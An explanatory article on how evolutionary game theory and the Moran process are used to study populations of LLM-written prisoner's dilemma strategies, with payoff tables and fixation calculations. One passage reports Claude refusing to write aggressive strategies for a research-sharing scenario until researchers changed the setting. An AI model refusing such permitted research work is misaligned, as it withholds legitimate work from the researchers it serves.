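# Evolutionary game theory as a test of how language models behave in groups: the Moran process, population mix and sampling error

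## Background: repeated games, evolving populations and why language models are tested with them

Evolutionary game theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how behaviours spread through a population whose members copy whoever does well. Biologists developed it to explain behaviour such as animal conflict, and economists, sociologists and philosophers later used it to study norms. Since January 2025 a few researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to know which behaviour would spread if many people let these systems act for them and copied whichever agents earned most.

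Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that send requests to one online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can take as much capacity as it can get or hold back. If too many take freely, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot identify or negotiate with one another, and they act too fast for users to approve each decision. Users still choose the model and its general instruction, such as to look after the user alone or to consider the group. Users also talk to each other, and someone whose assistant does badly may switch to a friend's setup. Whether the service stays usable then depends on which setups do better, given what everyone else is running.

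### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Most of this research uses a simpler conflict of the same kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, with 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who each reason correctly about their own interest end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 points each per round, which is still less than they would earn by both cooperating.

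Repetition changes the payoff calculation because a player can now base its next move on the opponent's last one. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, or L + 4 points over L rounds. A player who always cooperates scores 3L, which is higher if the match lasts more than two rounds.

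If both players know which round is the last, both should defect in it, because no retaliation can follow. Defecting in the round before then has no later consequences either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a study linking game theory and computer simulation, sets out this argument and the usual way around it, which is to leave players unsure when the game will stop. But when the game is likely enough to continue, anything from full cooperation to constant defection can be rational, so we can't predict what players will do from theory alone.

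Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs and played every entry against every other. Tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against a small field and then a second one with 63 strategies. Axelrod had reported a single run of the second tournament. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate relative of it, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31%. When the researchers added newer strategies, they also found that the original field had especially suited tit-for-tat. Its victory therefore depended partly on luck and partly on which other strategies were entered, and both also matter when a language model writes the entries.

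### From players to populations

Classical game theory studies what a reasoning player should choose. In evolutionary game theory, players don't reason; each member of the population has a type, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection, and plays it. Members meet and collect payoffs, and the types that earn more become more common. In biology, a payoff stands for reproductive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that evolution can also be cultural, meaning a change in beliefs and norms over time. The payoff then determines how likely others are to imitate a member. Studies of language models rely on this cultural reading, since users drop assistants that serve them badly.

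A type's payoff usually depends on how common the type is. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher used this fact in 1930 to explain why many species have about as many males as females, even where most males never mate. If females are plentiful, the average male has more grandchildren than the average female, so parents who produce sons do better, and the surplus of females shrinks. The reverse happens when males are plentiful, so the population settles near equal numbers without any animal intending it.

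One example is a large population whose members meet at random and play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with a share x cooperating. On average, a cooperator earns 3x, while a defector earns 5x from cooperators and 1 − x from other defectors, for a total of 1 + 4x. The defector always earns 1 + x more, so cooperators dwindle until none remain. A population made up entirely of cooperators would stay that way if left alone, but even a small group of defectors would eventually replace them.

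An equilibrium here is a state where the population settles, and it can contain more than one type. The standard example is a contest between "hawks", who fight over a resource until they win or are injured, and "doves", who retreat when attacked. If the resource adds V to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts a larger amount C, hawks do well while they are rare and badly once they mostly meet each other. A large population can then settle with a share V/C of hawks. The language-model simulations of the prisoner's dilemma cannot end in such a mixture. Their populations are small and no new types enter, so chance eventually removes every type but one.

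### Evolutionary stability

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought a more exact notion of equilibrium into wide use in 1973. Write π(a | b) for the payoff of type a against type b. A resident type σ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other type μ, one of two conditions holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

Rare newcomers meet residents almost all the time, so the comparison depends mainly on how well each type does against residents. If the two types tie, the occasional meetings with newcomers determine which does better. The definition assumes a very large population and a small enough group of newcomers.

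Three simple strategies are enough to try it out. The table shows the row player's average points per round in a 1,000-round match, the same length as in the language-model studies of this game.

| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.999 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1.004 | 1 |

Constant defection passes the test for evolutionary stability, because against a defector it earns 1, while tit-for-tat earns 0.999 and unconditional cooperation earns nothing. Tit-for-tat fails, although a lone defector cannot spread among tit-for-tat players, since it earns 1.004 where they earn 3. An unconditional cooperator earns exactly what they do, and the second condition also produces a tie, so selection does not remove cooperators and their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once they make up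 about half the population, a constant defector earns more than anyone else and can spread. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this as an indirect invasion, and notes that no strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game if the theory admits every possible strategy.

Passing the test can also mean little. In this table, constant defection is stable by a margin of only a thousandth of a point per round. If tit-for-tat players make up more than roughly one in 2,000 of the population, they earn more than the defectors, because each gains far more from a match with another tit-for-tat player than it loses in the first round against a defector.

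The same check works on strategies that a language model wrote. Willis and colleagues prompted OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o for strategies, and each prompt asked for one of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative or neutral). Under their plainest prompt, the average payoffs per round, again to the row player, were:

| | Against cooperative | Against neutral | Against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
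| Neutral | 2.99 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 2.26 | 1.81 |

Against an aggressive opponent, the aggressive type does best, 1.81 to 1.55, so it is evolutionarily stable, as Willis and colleagues point out. But against cooperative opponents, the cooperative type does best. It earns far more than the aggressive type but only 0.01 more than the neutral type, a difference too small to rely on when each attitude is represented by only 25 sampled strategies. A large population of either cooperators or aggressors would therefore resist a few of the other. If those were the only two types, the aggressive type would earn more only when it made up more than about 78% of the population.

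The payoff table alone does not determine which strategy wins. The starting mix also matters, and in a population of a dozen, chance in the copying can push the group past a threshold that a large population would not cross. The researchers therefore simulate the process many times instead of stopping at the stability check.

### Why a score for one model is not enough

Cooperativeness is hard to rate by testing a single model, as developers routinely do for capabilities, because the results depend on the other players. In the ChatGPT-4o table, the cooperative type earns between 1.55 and 3.00 points a round depending on whom it meets, which also determines whether it beats the aggressive type. Copying then changes the mix of types, which changes the payoffs.

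There is also experimental evidence that groups of language models behave in ways that a test of one member would miss. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent chose from a list of ten letters, tried to match its partner's choice, and remembered only its last five encounters. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a larger group, yet every population converged on one shared letter. Agents running on Llama-2-70b-Chat or Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable preference among the ten letters on their first move, so a test of first choices would have found no bias. Their populations still ended on some letters far more often than on others. In a version with two letters, the bias appeared by an agent's third encounter, because agents reacted unevenly to mixed records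 of success and failure.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, found something similar with newer models. They placed 17 agents on a circle, and at every step each agent read a description of where the others stood and chose to advance, stay or move back. All the populations of GPT-5.4 Mini agents drew together at both positive step sizes tested when the description was a short numerical summary, but none did when it was a histogram of the same positions. Populations of Claude agents showed the reverse pattern at the larger step size. The researchers also tested each model separately on fixed arrangements of agents. Claude tended to move towards the others under the numerical summary as well, even though its populations failed to align under that summary at the larger step size.

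Neither experiment involves a conflict of interest or the copying of successful types, and in both the models chose every move live. The experiments are good evidence that groups should be studied directly, but much weaker evidence that the kind of simulation described here captures what real groups would do.

### The procedure and the main studies

Researchers prompt a model to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, usually 25 for each attitude, and have a model turn the prose into short programs. The programs play one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and the average payoffs for each pair of attitudes fill a payoff table like the one for ChatGPT-4o. The researchers then simulate a population, typically twelve players with four of each attitude. Every player plays every other, using a random strategy of its attitude for each match. A copying rule called the Moran process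 then picks one player to copy, favouring those with high payoffs, and replaces a randomly chosen player with the copy. The cycle repeats until all twelve share one attitude. After a hundred or more runs, the researchers report the equilibrium shares, which are the fractions of runs that ended all aggressive, all cooperative and all neutral.

Willis and colleagues introduced this procedure in January 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar applied it to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (May 2026), and to four Chinese models in *Not a Monolith* (August 2026). Related papers from 2026 study larger groups instead of pairs. Willis and colleagues study games with up to 256 players, and *Cooperation Without Adaptation* studies a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group avoids a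 disaster only if its members contribute enough.

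## From prompts to a payoff table: how a model's behaviour is captured

To simulate a population, researchers need to know what each type earns against every other type. To include a language model, they have to turn its behaviour into players that can play each other thousands of times. Willis and colleagues did this in 2025 by having ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies before any match began. Later studies kept most of this design, but some changed how the strategies were turned into code, which makes models harder to compare.

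### Asking a model for strategies

Willis and colleagues asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies to find out which attitude does best, and whether a model writes better strategies for some attitudes than for others. A model that wrote better aggressive strategies than cooperative ones could push a population towards aggression, even if it was pleasant in ordinary conversation.

The wording of a prompt can change how well a model does a task, so the researchers tried three prompt styles:

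- *Default* describes the game and asks for a strategy in plain English.
- *Refine* starts the same way, but the model then lists criticisms of its own strategy and rewrites it to meet them.
- *Prose* hides the game at first. The model reads one of four real-world scenarios with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade, and writes a general plan. Only then does it learn the rules of the game and adapt the plan to them.

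The disguise in Prose didn't work very well, because both models seemed to recognise the game's structure and used strategies from game theory. Willis and colleagues suggest that models will reason about real situations in the same way. This goes further than their evidence supports, since they built the scenarios to match the game.

Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the scenario involved a researcher deciding whether to share findings with a colleague. The team needed a full set of strategies, so they changed the setting to commercial engineering, and the refusals stopped. But refusals are also part of how a model behaves, and a payoff table can't record them.

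Willis and colleagues collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt style and attitude, or 75 for each pairing of model and style. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single strategy would be a poor guide to what it tends to write. They don't explain why they stopped at 25. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle now, since Zúñiga Bolívar paid $39.90 in August 2026 to generate 1,800 strategies from four Chinese models. In their 2026 study of larger groups, Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies per attitude for each model and game. They also split each attitude among four near-synonyms, such as "selfish" and "opportunistic", so that the results wouldn't depend on one word.

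### Turning prose into programs

The models first write each strategy in prose, which separates working out the strategy from coding it. The prose also lets people read what the program is meant to do before they let it act. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT-4o then translated every strategy into a short Python function that takes the moves so far and returns either "cooperate" or "defect".

Running code straight from a model is risky, so the researchers checked each program by hand and used a fixed library of strategies instead of asking for a new one before every match. They repaired a buggy program if the model's intention was clear, and otherwise deleted the strategy and generated another.

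Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who applied the method to four newer models in May, also regenerated strategies that wouldn't run. Willis and colleagues (2026) kept the prose description and redid only the code. That seems safer, because discarding the description too could fill a library with strategies that happen to be easy to program. The first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's paper also had two incomplete libraries for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Zúñiga Bolívar later regenerated them in full.

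### Matches and attitude-agents

Each of the 75 programs plays every other program once, which makes 2,775 matches of 1,000 rounds each. Over so many rounds the opening moves barely affect the average, so the payoff mostly reflects how two strategies play against each other once their behaviour has settled.

Willis and colleagues ran 20 such tournaments and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance when a strategy uses random numbers or a match has action noise, but it gives no information about other strategies the model could have written.

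The players in the simulated population are attitude-agents, which draw a strategy at random from the 25 for their attitude before every match. Willis and colleagues describe this as imitating players who devise a new strategy for each encounter. Because a copy inherits only the attitude, redrawing also prevents a single mislabelled strategy from taking over the population. If players kept their strategies permanently and one "aggressive" strategy was really close to tit-for-tat, copying could spread it until the run ended "all aggressive" with everyone cooperating.

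The drawback is that selection acts on a library's average payoff and can't single out its best strategy. Whether that is realistic depends on what users can learn from each other. In 2026, Willis and colleagues assumed that users can tell a friend which model and attitude they use but usually don't know the exact strategy their assistant follows. If users could pass on the strategy itself, the fixed-strategy version would be more realistic.

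Because of the redrawing, one number is enough to describe what an attitude earns on average against another. If a₁ to a₂₅ are the aggressive strategies and c₁ to c₂₅ the cooperative ones, the aggressive attitude's payoff against the cooperative one is

u(A, C) = (1/625) Σᵢ Σⱼ π(aᵢ | cⱼ),

where π(aᵢ | cⱼ) is the average payoff per round of strategy aᵢ against cⱼ. The sum covers 625 pairings, but these come from only 50 strategies, so they carry far less independent information than 625 separate observations would.

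### Live play and personas

The more obvious method is to let the model play, showing it the history so far and asking for its next move. Willis and colleagues avoided this largely because of a study by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, which tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4 played correctly after about three rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, and it gradually improved against opponents that cycled through moves. But it had only a slight edge over opponents that copied or countered its last move. This weakness is serious in the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move.

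Fan and colleagues also found that the models could predict an opponent correctly and then fail to act on the prediction. In a simpler two-choice game, GPT-4 named the opponent's best move at least 95% of the time when asked to predict it first, but then picked its best reply only 60–75% of the time. When the researchers supplied the prediction, GPT-4 picked the right reply every time.

GPT-4 is now old, but some newer models have similar trouble. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and MQube Cognition studied a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. It played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed opponents while the researchers measured, sentence by sentence, which opponent it identified. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, its final identification was wrong. In about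 95% of those rounds, it had identified tit-for-tat correctly earlier in its reasoning and then changed its answer. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection and defected more. Some of this confusion was unavoidable, since the model saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten mutual defections the two opponents look the same.

Neither study tested a leading current model, so poor live play is a weaker reason for writing strategies in advance than it was in January 2025. Cost is still a strong reason, because live play would need a call to the model for each of the 5.55 million moves in a single tournament of the size described above.

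Another advantage of a program is that researchers can check it before using it, by running it when reading the code isn't enough to tell how it will behave. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read the code of 239 human-written strategies and judge whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time.

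Still, a fixed program differs from a model that decides each move live. The program can respond to its opponent only through rules the model wrote beforehand, and it can behave badly in situations those rules don't cover. A model playing live could change its approach when something unexpected happens, or drift away from the attitude in its prompt. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tried an intermediate design, in which the model Kimi K2 wrote a program for a ten-round match, read the opponent's program and the results, and then wrote a new one, for ten matches in a row. This captures how a model revises its plans, which a library of one-off strategies leaves out.

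Researchers can also record a reason for every move in live play. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected about 32,000 such explanations from models playing evolutionary tournaments. But live results can depend on trivial details of the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told pairs of agents to be strategic and maximise their payoff, and changed only the layout of that instruction. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the instruction was a descriptive bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Layout could matter just as much in a prompt that asks for a whole strategy, and it would then influence all 25 strategies at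 once.

Other researchers assign the model a persona, meaning a personality to act out. *NetworkGames* (2025) gave a small Llama model 16 personality types and found that the "Feeling" types cooperated much more. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated more when prompted to be agreeable.

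Suzuki and Arita (2023), in *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior*, let the personality descriptions themselves evolve. For each description, they asked a Llama 2 model for its next move after each of the 16 possible histories of the previous two rounds, and the answers became a table of responses. Successful descriptions left more copies, and the model occasionally reworded one to be slightly more cooperative or selfish. In the run they describe in detail, cooperation fell to about 20% of moves, climbed above 70%, fell to about 10% and rose again within 1,000 generations. Like a written program, the table is fixed before play, but the model answered each history separately, so it never had to form an overall plan.

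Persona studies measure how a model portrays a kind of person, which may depend on stereotypes as much as on strategy. An attitude prompt is closer to an instruction a user might give an assistant.

| Approach | What the model supplies | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written strategies | A complete plan before play | How well the model plans for a given attitude | Changes of mind during play |
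| Live moves | One decision per round | Decisions in context, sometimes with reasons | Long matches and large populations, because of cost |
| Personas | Moves in character | How the model portrays a personality | What it would do for a user who only stated a goal |

### Do the strategies match their labels?

Prompting a model for an aggressive strategy doesn't guarantee one, so Willis and colleagues measured how often each attitude cooperated. Under the Default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26–30% of rounds, whichever attitude they faced. Its cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds, but in only 37% and 42% respectively against aggressive opponents, so they clearly retaliated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies cooperated less often than ChatGPT-4o's, in 15% of rounds against cooperative opponents and 21% against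 other aggressive ones. The rate was higher against aggressive opponents partly because some of the strategies tried cooperating after a long run of mutual defection.

So the labels are right on average, but "aggressive" means different things in different models. Under the same prompt style, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated in Zúñiga Bolívar's August study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperated 41% of the time with each other and 63% with cooperative opponents in the May study. A population that ends "all aggressive" would be much worse off if its strategies came from Qwen3-Max than if they came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

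Cooperative and neutral strategies, by contrast, are hard to tell apart. In the 2025 study, both usually cooperated in the first round and then played something like tit-for-tat. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle to distinguish the two attitudes in this game, or that training may have given them a cooperative bias that appears even when they're asked to be neutral. A simpler possibility is that tit-for-tat is a sensible choice for a neutral player in a long match, in which case the similarity would reflect the game as much as the model. The similarity isn't universal, since GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated with each other only 88% of the time.

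When copying begins, a population with four players of each attitude usually contains eight, the cooperative and neutral ones, that behave almost identically. Selection barely favours either of these two attitudes over the other, so luck largely decides which of them takes over. If the cooperative attitude wins more often than the neutral one, the difference may reveal very little about the model.

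Willis and colleagues also entered the three attitude-agents in a tournament with 11 standard algorithms written by people, including tit-for-tat and a player that moves at random, and repeated it 200 times. The cooperative and neutral agents did well and the aggressive ones did poorly, though ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agent improved markedly with the Refine prompt. The researchers caution that aggressive strategies might do better against other opponents, which is reasonable because Axelrod's results depended heavily on who entered. The attitude-agents' scores also varied more than those of many human-written algorithms, because each agent kept drawing strategies of uneven quality.

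### Reading a payoff table

The table below compares ChatGPT-4o's payoffs for the Default prompt, shown earlier, with those for Refine, in average points per round. It leaves out the neutral attitude, whose payoffs are close to the cooperative ones.

| Prompt style | Row player | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Default | Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |
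| Refine | Aggressive | 2.20 | 2.57 |
| Refine | Cooperative | 2.53 | 2.99 |

Each number is the average payoff to the player named in the row. When a Default aggressive strategy meets a cooperative one, the aggressive player earns 2.09 and the cooperative player earns 1.55, shown one row down and one column to the left.

The aggressive player wins the match, as those two numbers show, by 2.09 to 1.55. Comparing the numbers in one column within a prompt style shows which attitude earns a user more against a given opponent. Against a cooperative opponent, a user would earn 2.09 with an aggressive strategy and 3.00 with a cooperative one, so the aggressive user beats the opponent but earns less than a cooperative user would. Aggression is the better choice only against an aggressive opponent.

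Combining the payoffs with the cooperation rates gives a rough idea of what happens inside these matches. When the two attitudes meet, the aggressive strategies cooperate in 26% of rounds and the cooperative ones in 37%. Let x be the share of rounds in which both cooperate. Then:

- The cooperative player cooperates alone in 0.37 − x of the rounds.
- The aggressive player cooperates alone in 0.26 − x.
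- Both defect in the remaining 0.37 + x.

The aggressive player's average payoff is therefore 3x + 5(0.37 − x) + (0.37 + x), which simplifies to 2.22 − x. Since that payoff is 2.09, x is about 0.13. Both players defect in about half of all rounds, and the aggressive player exploits the other in only about a quarter. Much of the damage comes from mutual punishment. These are averages over many pairings, so some pairs may cooperate throughout while others never do.

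Under Refine, the cooperative attitude earns more than the aggressive one against aggressive opponents (2.53 to 2.20), cooperative opponents (2.99 to 2.57) and neutral opponents (2.99 to 2.63). Cooperation therefore *dominates* aggression, meaning that it does better whatever the opponent does, and a user has no reason to pick the aggressive attitude. Aggressive strategies still narrowly beat cooperative ones in a direct match, 2.57 to 2.53.

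Aggression becomes a worse choice under Refine, even though the aggressive strategies earn more. Because they cooperate more often, they gain 0.39 points against each other and 0.48 against cooperative opponents. But cooperative strategies benefit even more from this change, with their payoff against aggressive opponents rising from 1.55 to 2.53.

A payoff table can also show how little variety a library contains. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies under Default earn 1.000 against each other and 1.004 against cooperative ones. The cooperative strategies earn 0.999 in return and 3.000 among themselves. These are exactly the payoffs of constant defection and tit-for-tat in a 1,000-round match, so the 50 strategies amount to just those two when they play each other.

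### Who translates the strategies

The programs that produce these payoffs depend on the model that wrote the prose and on the model that translated it. Prose leaves some details open, so if a strategy says to forgive an isolated defection, the translator has to decide how many defections in how many rounds still count as isolated. A poor translator might also turn a careful plan into a program that retaliates at the wrong moment.

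In the May 2026 study, each provider's model coded its own strategies, so a difference between, say, Gemini and Claude could come from how they approach the game or from how well they write code. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this confound and says that separating the two would require one model to translate every provider's strategies into code. The August study of Chinese models used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of all four. A second model retranslated a tenth of the strategies as a check.

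The August paper presents its fixed translator as a departure from earlier work, and wrongly says that each provider's model translated its own strategies in the original 2025 study. Willis and colleagues state that they used ChatGPT-4o to convert both models' strategies because they weren't assessing coding ability. The May extension introduced coding ability as a confound, even though it describes its protocol as identical to the original. The August paper also calls itself the first comparison across labs to remove coding ability as an explanation, but the 2025 comparison of ChatGPT-4o with Claude already used a common translator.

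The 2025 setup had a different weakness, because ChatGPT-4o translated both its own strategies and Claude's. It may have understood its own prose better, which would put Claude at a disadvantage. In the August study, GPT-5.4 Mini had no strategies of its own to favour. But it could still have read one lab's style of writing more accurately than another's, even though it translated all the strategies.

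In their 2026 study, Willis and colleagues instead had each model code its own strategies. They accepted programs with faulty strategic logic as long as the code ran, because they wanted to see what the model would produce. That makes sense for predicting how an assistant would behave if it both planned and programmed for its user, but a single fixed translator is better for comparing how models approach cooperation.

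## The Moran process step by step

A payoff table shows how well each attitude does against the others. Predicting which attitude takes over also requires a rule for how payoffs change the population. Willis et al. and Zúñiga Bolívar use the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958 to describe how genes spread in a population of fixed size. Game theorists adopted it in the early 2000s. With two types, simple algebra gives its outcome exactly, so readers can recalculate the published results from the payoff tables.

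### The algorithm

Willis and colleagues start with twelve attitude-agents and repeat three steps:

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other eleven, which makes 66 matches. A player's *fitness* is its total payoff.
2. The process picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to fitness.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, with the same chance for everyone.

The loop stops at fixation, when all twelve players have the same attitude. No new attitudes enter, so one that dies out can't return. Willis and colleagues illustrate one run that started with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players. The neutral players disappeared first, and after 29 repetitions all the players were aggressive.

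Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, compare step 2 to a roulette wheel on which fitter players have larger fields. Suppose four aggressors and eight cooperators play with the payoffs from ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies. Counting points per round and adding them up over all eleven opponents:

- An aggressor meets three aggressors and eight cooperators, and earns 3 × 1.81 + 8 × 2.09 = 22.15.
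- A cooperator meets four aggressors and seven cooperators, and earns 4 × 1.55 + 7 × 3.00 = 27.20.

The four aggressors together hold 88.6 of the population's 306.2 points, so they fill 29% of the wheel, although they make up 33% of the population.

Payoffs don't affect step 3. The number of aggressors rises by one if the wheel lands on an aggressor (29%) and the copy replaces a cooperator (67%), which happens in about 19% of repetitions. It falls by one if the wheel lands on a cooperator (71%) and the copy replaces an aggressor (33%), which happens in about 24%. In the remaining 57%, the copy replaces a player with the same attitude and the mix doesn't change.

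When researchers apply the process to users and their assistants, the replaced player stands for someone who swaps their assistant for a copy of another user's. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that the Moran process never lets this person refuse. That makes sense in biology, because offspring can't choose their parents, but it's a strange assumption about people. In the example, cooperators earn 23% more than aggressors, yet in almost a fifth of repetitions a cooperator has to become an aggressor. In pairwise imitation, another common copying rule, players compare payoffs before they switch.

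### From payoffs to a fixation probability

With two types, the number of aggressors describes the whole population. Suppose i of the N players are aggressive. Write fᵢ for the total payoff of each aggressor and gᵢ for that of each cooperator. The calculation from the example then becomes

up(i) = [i fᵢ / (i fᵢ + (N − i) gᵢ)] × (N − i)/N

down(i) = [(N − i) gᵢ / (i fᵢ + (N − i) gᵢ)] × i/N

for the probabilities of gaining and losing an aggressor. Dividing down(i) by up(i) cancels everything except the payoffs:

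rᵢ = down(i) / up(i) = gᵢ / fᵢ.

If cooperators earn 1.23 times as much as aggressors, the population is 1.23 times as likely to lose an aggressor as to gain one.

Let φᵢ be the fixation probability of aggression when the population has i aggressors. With no aggressors it is 0, and with N it is 1. Anywhere in between, it must equal the average of the fixation probabilities after the next repetition, weighted by how likely each change is:

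φᵢ = up(i) φᵢ₊₁ + down(i) φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − up(i) − down(i)) φᵢ.

Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this into a relation between neighbouring differences:

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = rᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁).

The first aggressor raises the fixation probability from 0 to φ₁. A second adds r₁ times that amount, a third adds r₁r₂ times that amount, and so on. Once all N players are aggressive, the additions must total 1, which gives

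φ₁ = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯rₙ₋₁), where n = N.

For any other starting number, φᵢ is the sum of the first i terms in the bracket divided by the sum of all N terms. The game affects the result only through the N − 1 payoff ratios. Repetitions that leave the mix unchanged make a run longer but don't affect φᵢ.

### The neutral baseline

If both types always earn the same, every ratio is 1 and so is every term in the bracket. The fixation probability is then i/N, which is the starting share.

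A simpler argument gives the same answer. When payoffs are equal, the twelve players are interchangeable, so each has a one-in-twelve chance of being the ancestor of the final population. The chance that the ancestor is one of four aggressors is therefore four in twelve. Foster and colleagues prove that the size of the common payoff makes no difference, so a population in which everyone earns 1 point behaves like one in which everyone earns 3.

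To interpret equilibrium shares, researchers need to know what chance alone would produce. Suppose 60% of runs end with all players aggressive. If eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, chance would have produced 67%, so selection worked against aggression. If only four had started out aggressive, the same 60% would show a large advantage for aggression, because chance would have produced 33%.

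### A worked example with twelve players

The table applies the formula to the aggressive and cooperative strategies that ChatGPT-4o wrote under the Default prompt. Payoffs are averages per round.

| Aggressors | Aggressor earns | Cooperator earns | Ratio r | Aggression takes over | Neutral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.87 | 1.37 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2.74 | 1.33 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
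| 3 | 2.04 | 2.60 | 1.28 | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 1.23 | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.34 | 1.18 | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| 6 | 1.96 | 2.21 | 1.13 | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 1.94 | 2.08 | 1.07 | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 8 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 1.02 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 1.89 | 1.81 | 0.96 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 11 | 1.84 | 1.55 | 0.84 | 91.4% | 91.7% |

Multiplying the ratios together one after another gives the twelve terms in the bracket: 1, 1.37, 1.82, 2.32, 2.85, 3.36, 3.78, 4.05, 4.13, 3.97, 3.58 and 3.03. They add up to 35.26. A single aggressor therefore takes over with probability 1/35.26, or 2.8%. For four aggressors, the probability is the sum of the first four terms divided by the total, which is 6.51/35.26, or 18.5%. For eight, it is 20.56/35.26, or 58.3%.

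In a group of twelve, aggressors start to earn more than cooperators when they make up about 69% of the population, which is between eight and nine players. With the same payoffs, the threshold in a large population is about 78%. This is because players don't play themselves, so an aggressor faces one fewer aggressive opponent than a cooperator does, a noticeable difference in a group of twelve.

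Aggression stays below its baseline in every row, including the last three, where aggressors earn more. Nine aggressors start with an advantage, but a couple of unlucky replacements can erase it. As the number of aggressors falls, the cooperators' lead grows to as much as 37%, whereas the aggressors never lead by more than 18%. The fixation probability accounts for all of these possible paths, unlike a comparison of starting payoffs.

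### Stability in a small population

Aggression is evolutionarily stable in this game by the usual definition, so a few cooperators in a large aggressive population would die out. But in the group of twelve, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 8.6% (100% − 91.4%), slightly more than the 8.3% it would have if payoffs made no difference.

The lone cooperator starts at a disadvantage. It earns 1.55 points a round while each aggressor earns 1.84, and the first change in the mix removes it 54% of the time. But three lucky copies are enough to bring the mix to four cooperators and eight aggressors, where the cooperators earn more, and their lead grows with each further copy. In a population of thousands, cooperators would have to spread from one player to over a fifth of the population while earning less than the aggressors.

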